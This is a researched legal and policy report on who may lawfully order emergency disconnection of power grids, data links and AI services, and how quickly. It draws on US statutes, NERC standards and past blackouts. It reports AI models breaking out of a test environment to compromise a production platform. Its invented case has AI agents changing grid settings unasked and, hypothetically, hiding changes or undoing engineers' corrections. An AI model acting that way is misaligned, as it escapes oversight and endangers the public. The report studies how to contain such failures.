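# Legal authority and decision speed for emergency disconnection of critical infrastructure

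## What emergency disconnection means and what a lawful order needs

Emergency disconnection means deliberately cutting a facility, region or sector off from electricity, data links or an AI service to stop harm spreading. Grid operators do it when they black out some districts to keep the rest of the network running, and governments do it when they order mobile companies to suspend service. In June 2026 the US government gave an AI company a legal order, and the company responded by switching off two of its models for every customer. Employees of private companies usually carry out disconnections, but the legal authority to order a disconnection often belongs to someone else, under a statute written for one kind of emergency that may fit the next one badly.

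In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that as AI becomes more embedded in essential services, its unintended failures could disrupt several of them at once. Anyone who wants to stop such a failure by disconnecting a system needs the legal power to do so, and needs to use it before the damage is done.

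### Critical infrastructure

In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would debilitate security, the national economy, public health or safety (U.S. Code, *Critical infrastructures protection*). The definition is still law, and federal agencies work with 16 designated sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so an order to disconnect part of it will usually have to bind a company.

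In the same section, Congress made it national policy that any disruption of critical infrastructure be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect" and "manageable". An official who orders a disconnection deliberately causes a disruption, and has to defend it as smaller than the one it is meant to prevent.

Federal officials have struggled to decide which facilities qualify as critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service reports that a Department of Homeland Security database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A separate priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. Policy has partly moved from protecting listed assets to keeping functions such as electricity supply going when some assets fail. The focus on functions is more useful to anyone about to cut a supply, because they need to know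 which hospitals and pumping stations would lose power with a substation, not just that the substation is vital.

### Three kinds of disconnection

People often use "shutting it down" to mean any of three acts. Cutting electricity means opening switches so that no current reaches a building, district or region. Cutting data links means blocking the connections machines use to exchange traffic, while the power stays on. Stopping an AI service means the supplier halts a model or refuses requests to it, while the power and networks stay on.

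A power over one of these need not include the others:

- **Electricity.** Under section 215A of the US Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can issue emergency orders to protect the grid once the President has identified a grid security emergency. The section gives the Secretary no power to make a mobile operator drop its customers' traffic.
- **Data links.** Suppose a government may order mobile companies to suspend service in a province. Homes there keep their electricity, and software that runs on a power company's own private network carries on as before.
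- **AI services.** The June 2026 order concerned two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would stay available, and nobody lost power or an internet connection.

### Authority, capability and duty

Legal authority is the right to order a disconnection or carry one out. Technical capability is the practical means of doing it, and a duty to act is a legal obligation to use those means. An engineer in a control room may be able to black out a city without the legal authority to do so. A minister may have that authority but lack the technical means, and neither person necessarily has a duty to act.

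The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, draws a fairly clear line between the capability to shut down an AI model and the authority to order a shutdown. The sponsor's text of 13 July 2026 would require large AI companies to maintain the capability to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security "may" order those steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, but would have no duty to do so. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days, and a company that defied an emergency order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that officials would not get their own switch or direct access to a developer's servers. The bill is not law, and in late November 2026 it was still in the House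 Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, and adds that "reporting is not response". A regulator can receive a report on time and still have no lawful way to stop the system it describes.

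An order's effect also depends on the recipient's technical capability. The June directive barred foreign nationals from the two models but did not order a general shutdown, as the CADE Project notes in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time, according to Tom's Hardware in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

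### Six questions to ask of every power

Statutes on electricity, telephones and AI are hard to compare because they use different terms, but the same six questions apply to all of them. The June 2026 directive, for example, answers some of these questions and leaves others unanswered.

| Question | What an answer has to settle | The June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders? | Which office holds the power, and whom it must consult first | The US government, through the Commerce Department |
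| Whom does the order bind? | The addressee: the person or company that must obey | Anthropic; its customers lost the service without being addressees |
| What triggers it? | The facts that must exist, or that the official must believe to exist | Anthropic received no specific details, and understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| What may it require? | The acts that the official can demand, and their limits | Suspending access for foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own staff |
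| How long does it last? | An expiry date, and the conditions for renewal | Anthropic announced no end date; Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, as Tom's Hardware reported |
| Who reviews it? | A court, a legislature or a senior official, and whether the order stands in the meantime | Anthropic named no reviewer, and argued that such decisions need a transparent statutory process |

The trigger deserves the closest reading, because the power can't be used if the facts fall outside it, even when every other feature is in order. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the episode as a reason for their bill. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during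 structured testing, so Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would probably not trigger the new power.

If an appeal automatically suspended an order, a company could defeat the order just by appealing, because the emergency might be over before anyone ruled. The House of Representatives bill would therefore let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but require it to comply while it waits.

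### Loss of control, and why planners think of disconnection

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. A program that makes a string of bad decisions has malfunctioned, but its operators have not lost control of it if they can promptly close it.

Published definitions of loss of control differ mostly in how severe the situation must be. Somani and colleagues describe situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research group Apollo Research, grades cases by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report sets a higher threshold, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's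 control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the same wording. This definition suits a study of catastrophes but would make a poor legal trigger, because nobody can know in the first minutes of a failure how costly it will be to regain control.

Governments have started to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In the United States, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior officials of the National Security Council. RAND explains that in the scenario, AI had taken control of robots, drones and the control systems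 for water and power.

These plans include disconnection because less drastic measures may fail. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but say they may not be enough, and warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They ask developers to prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so an official with the power to order disconnection has no agreed point at which to use it.

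Gruetzemacher argues that people can stop an AI system without understanding what it is doing, because it needs machines, networks and electricity that they can take away. Gruetzemacher lists five such dependencies, roughly from least to most collateral damage if shut down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power.

The taxonomy built on this idea sorts incidents by cause and responses by severity. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally works against human control. In an accidental one, people lose control for structural reasons, for example because many systems interact faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher argues for handling accidental incidents with circuit breakers, which are automatic disconnections that are set up in advance and easy to reset, like the halts that stop share trading in a crash. For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher argues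 for escalation, in which officials authorise each harsher step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

The responses come in three classes:

- Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 places serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as closing cloud regions or cutting parts of a network.
- Class 2 is a widespread shutdown that can include the power supply.

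Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that a response is justified only when the incident would do damage of at least the same order as the response itself. Circuit breakers are generally a bad fit for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

Nobody has tried this proposal in a real catastrophe. Its biggest gap, which matters a good deal for law, is that it does not explain how to tell an accident from the work of an adversary while the incident is being detected. Gruetzemacher concedes this gap, and the right response depends on the distinction. The framework's national circuit breakers also include a regulator with authority to order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across sectors, but whether any existing statute creates such a regulator is a separate question.

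### The test case

In this invented case, forty electricity companies use AI agents from the same supplier in their grid-control software. These agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting in software or on networks. At 02:00, agents at several of the companies begin changing protection settings without being asked. These settings determine when automatic switches isolate a faulty line or transformer. Equipment can burn out before the switch opens if the settings are too loose, and healthy lines drop out of service if they are too tight. There is no attacker, the cause is unknown, and the supplier's data centres are in two countries.

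This looks like what Gruetzemacher calls a "cascade event", a failure that spreads through loosely connected AI systems faster than people can supervise them and without any system intending it. But the engineers on shift don't know this at 02:05. They see settings changing at several companies at once, which is also what a cyberattack might look like. The person giving the order may not learn for days that there was no attacker, and this matters wherever a legislature has made an attack the condition for such an order.

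All three kinds of disconnection are possible in principle, but each has a drawback, and none would restore the altered settings. The supplier could stop the service, but this would cut off all forty companies at once, including those where the agents are behaving well. If the supplier does this promptly and voluntarily, no order is needed. If it hesitates, a government can issue orders only to data centres within its jurisdiction, and the other country may disagree. Each electricity company could instead cut its data link to the supplier, but an order might have to reach up to forty companies in the middle of the night, and cutting the link works only if the agents depend on it. Cutting electricity to the data centres would be slow if they have backup generators, and cutting it to the public would cause the harm that disconnection is meant to prevent.

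In a variant of the case, the same failure occurs at telephone companies, where the agents run in the software that controls the networks and begin changing settings there. Different statutes apply, and different officials are involved. The variant also creates a practical problem, because an official may need those same networks to deliver the order.

The relevant measure in either version is the decision time, which runs from the first sign of failure to completed disconnection. It consists of detection, confirmation, decision, transmission of the order, and execution. In the test case, it starts at 02:00, when the first setting is altered, whether or not anyone is watching the screen.

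## Federal orders to the United States power grid

Two sections of the Federal Power Act, the main US statute on electricity, let the Energy Secretary issue emergency orders to companies that run the grid. Section 215A allows orders for almost any measure that protects the grid, probably including disconnection, but the President must first identify an actual or imminent attack or solar storm. Section 202(c) covers a wider range of causes and does not require the President to act, but Congress wrote it to keep electricity flowing in a shortage. Neither section fits the test case well, because the AI failure is not an attack and the useful response is to disconnect something.

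Congress enacted section 215A in the *FAST Act* (2015), which was mostly a transport law. No President seems to have used the section in its first decade, although the public might not know if one had. The section requires a President who declares a grid security emergency to promptly explain it to the relevant congressional committees, but not to publish the declaration. President Trump's "national energy emergency" of January 2025 was a separate declaration, and the Energy Secretary's later orders to keep power plants open relied on section 202(c).

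### What section 215A requires

The U.S. Code defines a grid security emergency as the "occurrence or imminent danger" of either of two kinds of event. The first is either a geomagnetic storm or a "malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse". It must disrupt electronic devices or networks essential to the grid, with "significant adverse effects" on the grid's reliability. An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can destroy electronics, and a geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by solar activity. The second kind of event is a direct physical attack with the same effects. Because imminent danger is enough, the President can act before a blackout occurs.

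The section protects "critical electric infrastructure". The definition is close to the general one for critical infrastructure, and likewise includes virtual assets, but it covers only the bulk-power system, which is the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. It excludes local distribution, such as the lines on a residential street. Congress made an exception for electric infrastructure serving facilities that the Secretary has designated as critical to national defence, so an order to protect the supply of a designated military base could also cover local lines.

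The President identifies the emergency in writing and gives the document to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary may then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever measures are "necessary in the judgment of the Secretary" to protect or restore reliability. Congress did not list the measures, but the wording seems broad enough to cover load shedding, cutting a control system's connection to the internet, and reloading last week's protection settings, which disconnecting the AI agents would not restore.

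Every measure ordered under section 215A has to serve the reliability of the grid. So if an AI model were attacking hospitals but not the grid, the Secretary could not use the section to cut power to the data centre running it.

An order can bind the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, or one of the regional bodies that enforce those standards. It can also bind "any owner, user, or operator" of the protected infrastructure. The Secretary must first consult potential recipients, an industry council, the Canadian and Mexican authorities, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and other federal agencies, but only "to the extent practicable" given the emergency and its urgency.

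Orders expire after 15 days at most. The Secretary can reissue an order for up to 15 days at a time, and Congress set no limit on the number of renewals. For each renewal, the President must make a new written determination that the emergency continues or that the measure is still required.

Congress also tried to remove some reasons for a company to hesitate:

- **Costs.** FERC must create a way for companies to recover substantial compliance costs if they spent the money prudently and cannot reasonably recover it through their ordinary rates or prices. If the order concerns the supply to a designated defence facility, the facility's owner or operator pays the full extra cost.
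- **Liability.** A company that has to break a reliability standard or another rule under the Federal Power Act in order to comply has not committed a violation. It gets similar protection under environmental law. Neither protection shelters gross negligence.

Neither of these protections expressly covers claims for damages caused by a deliberate power cut. If a factory owner lost a day's production and sued the electricity company, the company could argue that it was obeying a lawful order, but that defence would have to come from somewhere other than section 215A.

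### From the President's determination to a delivered order

Congress gave the Department of Energy 180 days, until about the start of June 2016, to write procedures that would let the Secretary use the power "expeditiously". The Department finished in January 2018. The steps in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) begin when the President's determination reaches the Department, so they do not speed up the President's decision.

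| Step | What happens | Can officials skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | The President gives the Secretary a written determination that identifies the emergency | No |
| Emergency council | The Deputy Secretary chairs at least one meeting of the Department's Emergency & Incident Management Council, which sets up task groups and makes recommendations | Yes, if the Secretary prefers another procedure |
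| Consultation | The Department seeks information and advice from industry bodies, affected companies, Canada, Mexico, and federal and state agencies | Yes, so far as it is impracticable |
| Order | The Secretary decides on the measures and issues the order | No |
| Delivery | The Department tells the addressees, through existing industry channels or by any faster means | No, but officials choose the channel |
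| Clarification or reconsideration | An addressee may write to the Secretary, but must comply in the meantime unless the Secretary suspends the order | Addressees need not ask |
| Compliance account | The Secretary may require a detailed account of what the addressee did | Yes |
| Termination | The order expires within 15 days unless the Secretary reissues it; the Secretary can also end it early | No, the time limit is fixed by statute |

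In an urgent case, officials could issue and deliver an order after a presidential determination without convening the council or consulting anyone outside the Department. The procedure sets no deadline in minutes or hours for these steps. The council must report "as expeditiously as possible and practicable", and the Secretary acts as quickly as he or she thinks the situation requires.

One commenter proposed that the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, an industry body that coordinates policy on the grid's security and resilience, vet every order before the Secretary issued it. The Department refused because it wanted to stay flexible in an unpredictable emergency (Federal Register, 2018). It did add state agencies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the list of bodies to consult.

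Skipping consultation saves time but leaves out the people most likely to notice that an order is impossible to carry out. A company that thinks an order conflicts with the technical limits of the grid should seek "immediate clarification" from the Department. Answering questions about a hastily drafted order may therefore use up some of the time saved.

It is also unclear what happens to a company that refuses an order. The Secretary may take enforcement action "in accordance with available enforcement authorities", but in 2018 the Department declined to say exactly which authorities those were.

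In 2018 the Department planned to hold more exercises with the industry, partly so that companies would understand their role in developing an order. It also confirmed that companies can act urgently on their own before any order arrives. In the test case, control-room staff would probably have acted by the time the White House had a draft determination.

### The "malicious act" problem

Much of the definition fits the test case. The devices that isolate faulty high-voltage lines are essential to reliability, and the AI agents change their settings electronically. Wrong settings at several companies at once could put a large part of the grid in imminent danger. But section 215A requires a "malicious act", and the agents' malfunction may not qualify as one.

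In ordinary English, a malicious act is one intended to cause harm, and the rest of the definition supports this reading. As punctuated, the definition seems to cover even an electromagnetic pulse only if someone uses it maliciously, although the Department's summary in the Federal Register lists the pulse without that condition. A geomagnetic storm is the only listed event that clearly requires no malice. Congress did not list software failure beside it or add a phrase such as "or other causes", which appears in section 202(c).

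A government lawyer could argue that the agents' conduct was malicious whether or not a person directed it, if they hid their changes from the engineers or reversed every correction the engineers made. Congress did not specify that the actor must be human, and in Gruetzemacher's adversarial incidents the adversary is an AI system. The lawyer might add that security specialists call software malicious because of what it does, but that comparison is weak because malicious software usually has an author who wanted to cause harm. The argument also depends on the agents behaving like adversaries, and nothing in the test case shows that they do.

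The government's argument is stronger in the first hour, when nobody can yet rule out a cyberattack. The President can act on an imminent danger, and a danger can be real on the available evidence even if the attack never happens. A determination that an attack appeared to be under way would therefore be defensible if it honestly reflected what officials knew.

The order would become much harder to defend if the supplier's engineers traced the failure to a bad software update at 03:00. The President would have lost the best reason for calling the event a grid security emergency, so good diagnostic work would weaken the government's authority to respond even though the settings were just as dangerous as before. Renewal after 15 days would only partly solve this problem. The President could find that a measure was still required without finding that the emergency continued, but a challenger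 could reply that there had never been a malicious act.

If the President knew from the start that the cause was an accident, section 215A would probably be unavailable. Congress could cover such accidents by adding serious failures of software or automated control systems to the definition, which already includes geomagnetic storms.

### Whether an order could bind the AI supplier

The supplier is the most obvious recipient of an order because it could stop the agents at all forty companies at once. But the Secretary can order the supplier to act only if it is an "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure.

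The supplier might be a user in the ordinary sense of the word, because its US data centres draw electricity from the grid. But almost everyone else does too, so under this reading the Secretary could give orders directly to a supermarket. The provision on costs also refers to "electric energy or services sold by such owners, operators, or users". This suggests that users are those who trade on the electricity system, such as companies that sell power across it. A firm that only buys electricity does not fit that description well.

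A more promising argument is that the supplier is an operator. Critical electric infrastructure can be "virtual", and software that controls high-voltage equipment might well qualify as a virtual asset of the bulk-power system. A supplier that runs this software from its own data centres arguably operates part of the grid. The electricity companies could answer that they operate the control system and only buy a service that feeds into it. The outcome may depend on how much control the supplier has in practice, including whether it can change or stop the agents without asking its customers.

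The Department does not appear to have had software suppliers in mind. When it estimated the rule's effect on small businesses, it expected most recipients of orders to belong to the industry category "Electric Bulk Power Transmission and Control". That prediction does not settle the legal meaning of "user" or "operator".

The Secretary could avoid the question by ordering the electricity companies to cut their links to the supplier and restore the earlier settings. The section plainly covers companies that own or operate high-voltage equipment. It usually doesn't cover a company that runs only local distribution lines, unless that company serves a designated defence facility. The Department could send the order through NERC's alert system and the industry's security information centre, but each company would still have to carry it out.

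The Secretary might also order an electricity company to cut power to the supplier's US data centres. That order would bind the electricity company, so the supplier's status would not matter. But the order would have to protect the grid, and the provision on who can receive orders covers only infrastructure "within the United States".

### What section 202(c) allows

Section 202(c) does not require malice. The Energy Secretary, acting without the President, may determine that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, or a shortage of the facilities, fuel or water needed to supply it, "or other causes". If the altered settings started to knock out transmission lines, they could cause a shortage of transmission facilities. It would not matter whether an attacker, a storm or an AI agent was responsible.

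The Department's regulation is a little narrower. It defines an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", which may follow an unexpected outage or breakdown, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026). The test case could meet this definition once equipment started going offline. At 02:05, with the settings changed but the power still on, the Secretary would have to rely on the risk of a shortage.

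The bigger obstacle is the limited scope of what the Secretary may order. Section 202(c) authorises "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", all of which serve to supply electricity. An order to stop supplying a district, or to cut a data link to an AI supplier, is hard to fit within these powers.

An argument that the statute allows disconnection would start with the word "delivery". The Secretary chooses the deliveries that will best meet the emergency, and might order a grid operator to send scarce electricity to hospitals and water plants. Lower-priority customers would get less, and some might get none. But this argument works only when there is a shortage to ration. It would not justify switching off a well-supplied data centre because of what its computers were doing.

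The Department's regulations on section 202(c), as listed in the Code of Federal Regulations, include a heading about disconnection of "temporary facilities". It concerns the removal of emergency connections rather than a general power to cut people off.

Section 202(c) could still help with a disconnection that someone else had authorised. If several companies isolated parts of their networks to stop the faulty settings from causing damage, the Secretary could order generators to run and neighbouring systems to send power to the affected areas to reduce the harm from the disconnection.

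### How the plant-retention orders stretched section 202(c)

The government's recent use of section 202(c) shows that officials can greatly expand their use of an emergency power before a court responds. According to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the Department issued 21 orders under the section between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane or extreme cold. It then issued 61 in two years. Many of the recent orders kept ageing power plants available after their planned retirement dates. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) names coal plants in Washington state, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado among these.

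The leading case concerns the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close at the end of May 2025 after years of preparation. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. On 23 May the Secretary ordered the company and the grid operator to keep the plant available for 90 days. The Department of Energy (2025) based the order on shortages of electricity and generating facilities in parts of the Midwest, "and other causes". *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, calls the order unprecedented in several ways and notes that regulators had already found the plant unnecessary for reliability.

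Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Inside Climate News reported that, at the hearing in May 2026, a lawyer for the environmental groups compared the order to using the emergency brake for a red light when the ordinary brake was working.

The judges agreed that the Secretary had gone too far. Under the test in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the Department must identify "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply that calls for immediate action". It must also show that the action has to come from the Department rather than the states. The court relied on three features of the law:

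- **Text.** The judges read "emergency" as a situation that needs immediate action. The danger itself can lie further off. In the court's example, a deteriorating nuclear plant might justify an order now if waiting would make a serious outage in three years unavoidable and the state would not act in time.
- **Structure.** Section 202(a) encourages voluntary coordination between regions, and section 202(b) lets FERC order connections at the request of a state or an electricity company. Congress placed section 202(c) after both, which suggested to the judges that it was a last resort.
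- **History.** States have regulated power plants for almost a century. The Department's interpretation would have let it choose which plants should run in any state, without going through the states' planning procedures.

The Department's own evidence also weakened its case. The National Law Review explains that the NERC assessment the Department cited had found adequate resources for normal peak demand. The Department also acknowledged that the grid operator had bought enough capacity for the summer. On rehearing, it instead cited a forecast that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The court considered this even further from an emergency, because states and regional bodies deal with such risks in their ordinary planning.

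Even after the ruling, the Secretary issued a seventh order for the Campbell plant in mid-November 2026. The order runs from 15 November to 12 February 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*, 2026). The owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open since the first order (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026).

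CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes the new order as defiance. The court had formally cancelled only the first order, which expired long before the ruling, but much the same objection applies to the Department's reasons for the later orders. The Department has asked the full court to rehear the case. A group of states led by West Virginia supports it and argues that the panel limited the Department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). On 18 November, Michigan and the environmental groups opposed a rehearing (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*).

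The D.C. Circuit's decision would make it harder for the government to argue that an AI malfunction is a malicious act. The court gave "emergency" a limited meaning even though Congress had followed its list of causes with "or other causes". Section 215A has no such phrase, so judges would have less room to read it broadly. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear term in a statute.

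The comparison has limits, because the Michigan ruling relied heavily on the states' authority over power plants. An order under section 215A would follow a presidential determination of a threat to national infrastructure, and judges might be more reluctant to question it. They might also be more forgiving of a mistake made at 02:20 than of a policy that the Department had renewed for more than a year.

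A court would almost certainly rule too late to affect the disconnection. The judges took until September 2026 to cancel a 90-day order from May 2025. An order under section 215A lasts 15 days, and a company must ask the Department for a rehearing before challenging it in court. The order usually stays in force in the meantime.

Congress has protected companies that break environmental rules to comply with a section 202(c) order, even if a court later sets the order aside, and the same protection applies to orders under section 215A. No equally explicit protection covers the other legal risks of cutting off customers. A company that received a disconnection order at 02:30 would want its lawyers to say whether the order was valid, and the word "malicious" would give the lawyers a reason to hesitate.

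## Grid operators' own authority to cut supply

Grid operators can cut off customers without government permission. In North America they have a legal duty to act when the grid is in danger, whatever the cause, whereas a federal order under section 215A requires a malicious act. Control-room staff can order a cut within minutes, and automatic switches can make one in a fraction of a second. But engineers wrote these rules around measurements such as frequency, voltage and line current, which could all still look normal at 02:05 in the test case. The operators would then have little reason to black out a district, and each company's freedom to switch off its own software would matter more.

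### Who can give orders

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act (separate from section 215A) makes NERC's reliability standards mandatory once FERC approves them. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved the core standards for running the grid in real time, and NERC has since updated some of them.

North America has more than a dozen reliability coordinators, each with the highest operating authority over a wide area of the grid. Below them, transmission operators run the high-voltage lines and balancing authorities match generation to demand. Generator operators run the power plants, and distribution providers deliver electricity to customers.

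NERC's *IRO-001-4* requires a reliability coordinator to protect the reliability of its area, either by acting directly or by issuing operating instructions that the companies operating the grid there must obey. *TOP-001-6*, also from NERC, gives transmission operators and balancing authorities a similar duty in their own areas, along with the power to instruct others. Control room operators therefore have both the authority to disconnect supply and a duty to do so when necessary to keep the grid reliable.

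A company can refuse an instruction only if it cannot physically carry it out, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It cannot refuse because it would lose revenue or because it doubts the coordinator's judgement. A company that refuses must tell the coordinator that it cannot comply, and auditors can later ask for a copy of the requirement it relied on. A company that ignores a valid instruction risks a federal penalty of more than $1 million per violation per day.

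A company also cannot delay by disputing whether there is an emergency. FERC wanted these instructions to be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies", and NERC rewrote the rule to match. There is no dispute here like the one over the word "malicious" in section 215A.

The companies that must obey a coordinator include distribution providers, most of which fall outside section 215A. They do not include software suppliers, so a coordinator could reach the AI supplier in the test case only through the electricity companies that buy its service.

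The forty companies might also be spread across several coordinators' areas, in which case no single coordinator could instruct them all directly. Under NERC's *IRO-014-3*, coordinators must help each other on request if they can. If they disagree about whether an emergency exists, the affected coordinators must operate as though it does. The coordinator that identified the emergency draws up an action plan, and the others must carry it out unless they physically can't or it would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The first coordinator to notice the altered settings could therefore set the response for its neighbours, even if they doubted there was an emergency.

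### The 30-minute limit and manual load shedding

Operators work within limits on how much power the grid can carry safely. Exceeding the most serious of these, called interconnection reliability operating limits, could lead to instability or to cascading outages, in which each failure overloads something else and causes the next. Under NERC's glossary, operators have at most 30 minutes to correct such a breach, and the engineers who set a limit can choose a shorter time. A transmission operator that exceeds the limit for longer than the time allowed violates TOP-001-6.

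Operators usually respond by changing the output of power plants or rerouting power. If these measures are too slow or too weak, they shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. NERC's *IRO-009-2* requires coordinators to have a plan, with actions "up to and including load shedding", for every such limit they identify at least a day ahead. A failure of AI agents across forty companies could create dangerous conditions that nobody had identified the day before. The coordinator would still have to act, but might have no plan to follow.

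In manual load shedding, the coordinator or transmission operator specifies how many megawatts to cut, and electricity companies choose circuits from lists they have already drawn up. In *When manual load shedding is necessary*, Pursley, Brown and Stephens call it "a last resort" for preventing a large cascading outage. All three work for electricity companies or grid operators in the central United States.

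Cutting power to the wrong circuits can deepen the emergency. Gas-fired power plants depend on wells, compressors and processing sites that often run on electricity, so cutting their power can reduce the fuel supply and take more plants offline. Natural gas fuel problems were the second largest cause of generator failures in the winter storm of February 2021, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5*. Under EOP-011-4, the current standard on emergency operations, transmission operators have to consider these gas facilities when they plan cuts. The new version also covers automatic load shedding and applies to more companies, including distribution providers, according to *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* by Texas RE, the body that enforces the standards in Texas.

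### Automatic load shedding

Some disconnections happen automatically, without a decision by anyone in the control room. The North American grid runs at 60 hertz (Hz), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. If it falls too far, power plants disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse. Engineers therefore install relays, devices that measure the frequency and open a switch when it drops below a chosen threshold. NERC says these schemes are meant to stop the frequency from falling and help it recover.

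Planners design each scheme years in advance. Under NERC's *PRC-006-5*, it must cope with an imbalance of up to 25%, using the formula

imbalance = (demand − generation) ÷ demand.

An area that uses 10,000 megawatts (MW) and generates 7,500 MW is at that limit. In simulations, the frequency must stay above a prescribed curve for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

The cuts come in steps so that a small shortage doesn't black out a quarter of customers. In 2021 the Texas scheme would have cut 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% at 58.9 Hz and 25% at 58.5 Hz. In the Southeast, a standard from SERC, the regional reliability body, spaces the steps 0.2 to 0.5 Hz apart and allows none below 58.4 Hz. A relay must wait at least six cycles, or a tenth of a second, before signaling a disconnection, so that it doesn't react to a momentary dip.

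Individual companies have little freedom to depart from these plans. Under the standard from NPCC (2012), the regional body for the Northeast, a company that needed different stages had to tell its planners and give them a technical study showing that the change would do no significant harm.

The relays act quickly because they check only whether the frequency has fallen below a set threshold. They respond the same way whether a storm or an AI agent caused the fall, but they don't respond to dangers that leave the frequency unchanged. On 28 April 2025, the automatic schemes in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers as planned, but both countries' mainland grids still collapsed. Excessive voltage had started the failure, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage.

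In the test case, the AI agents are changing protection settings, and these relays have settings too. If the agents can reach the relays, they could disable the automatic scheme or make it cut off customers while the frequency is normal. A coordinator should therefore find out early whether the agents have access to them.

### Ohio in 2003 and Texas in 2021

On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had the authority to shed load but did not use it. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the electricity company serving Cleveland and Akron, failed shortly after 14:14, and the staff did not notice. Three major lines then touched overgrown trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Power shifted onto smaller lines, which overloaded and began to fail. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected and set off a cascade that nobody could stop. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million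 people in the United States and Canada had lost power, and the affected area had been using about 61,800 MW.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the official inquiry into the August 2003 blackout, concluded in 2004 that operators would have had to cut at least 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron to have a chance of preventing it. That is about a fortieth of what the region eventually lost. The inquiry also warned that even a large cut might have been too late by 15:46, when FirstEnergy and its neighbours were beginning to recognise the danger. The operators' authority to cut supply was of little use because they did not realise in time that they needed it. NERC afterwards required FirstEnergy to be able to reduce demand in the area by 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an instruction.

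In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power plants in Texas while demand for heating was high. ERCOT, which operates the state's main grid, ordered a first supply cut of 1,000 MW at about 01:20. Plants kept failing, and at 01:51 the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. If it had stayed below that level for nine minutes, power plants could lawfully have disconnected themselves, which would probably have brought down the whole grid.

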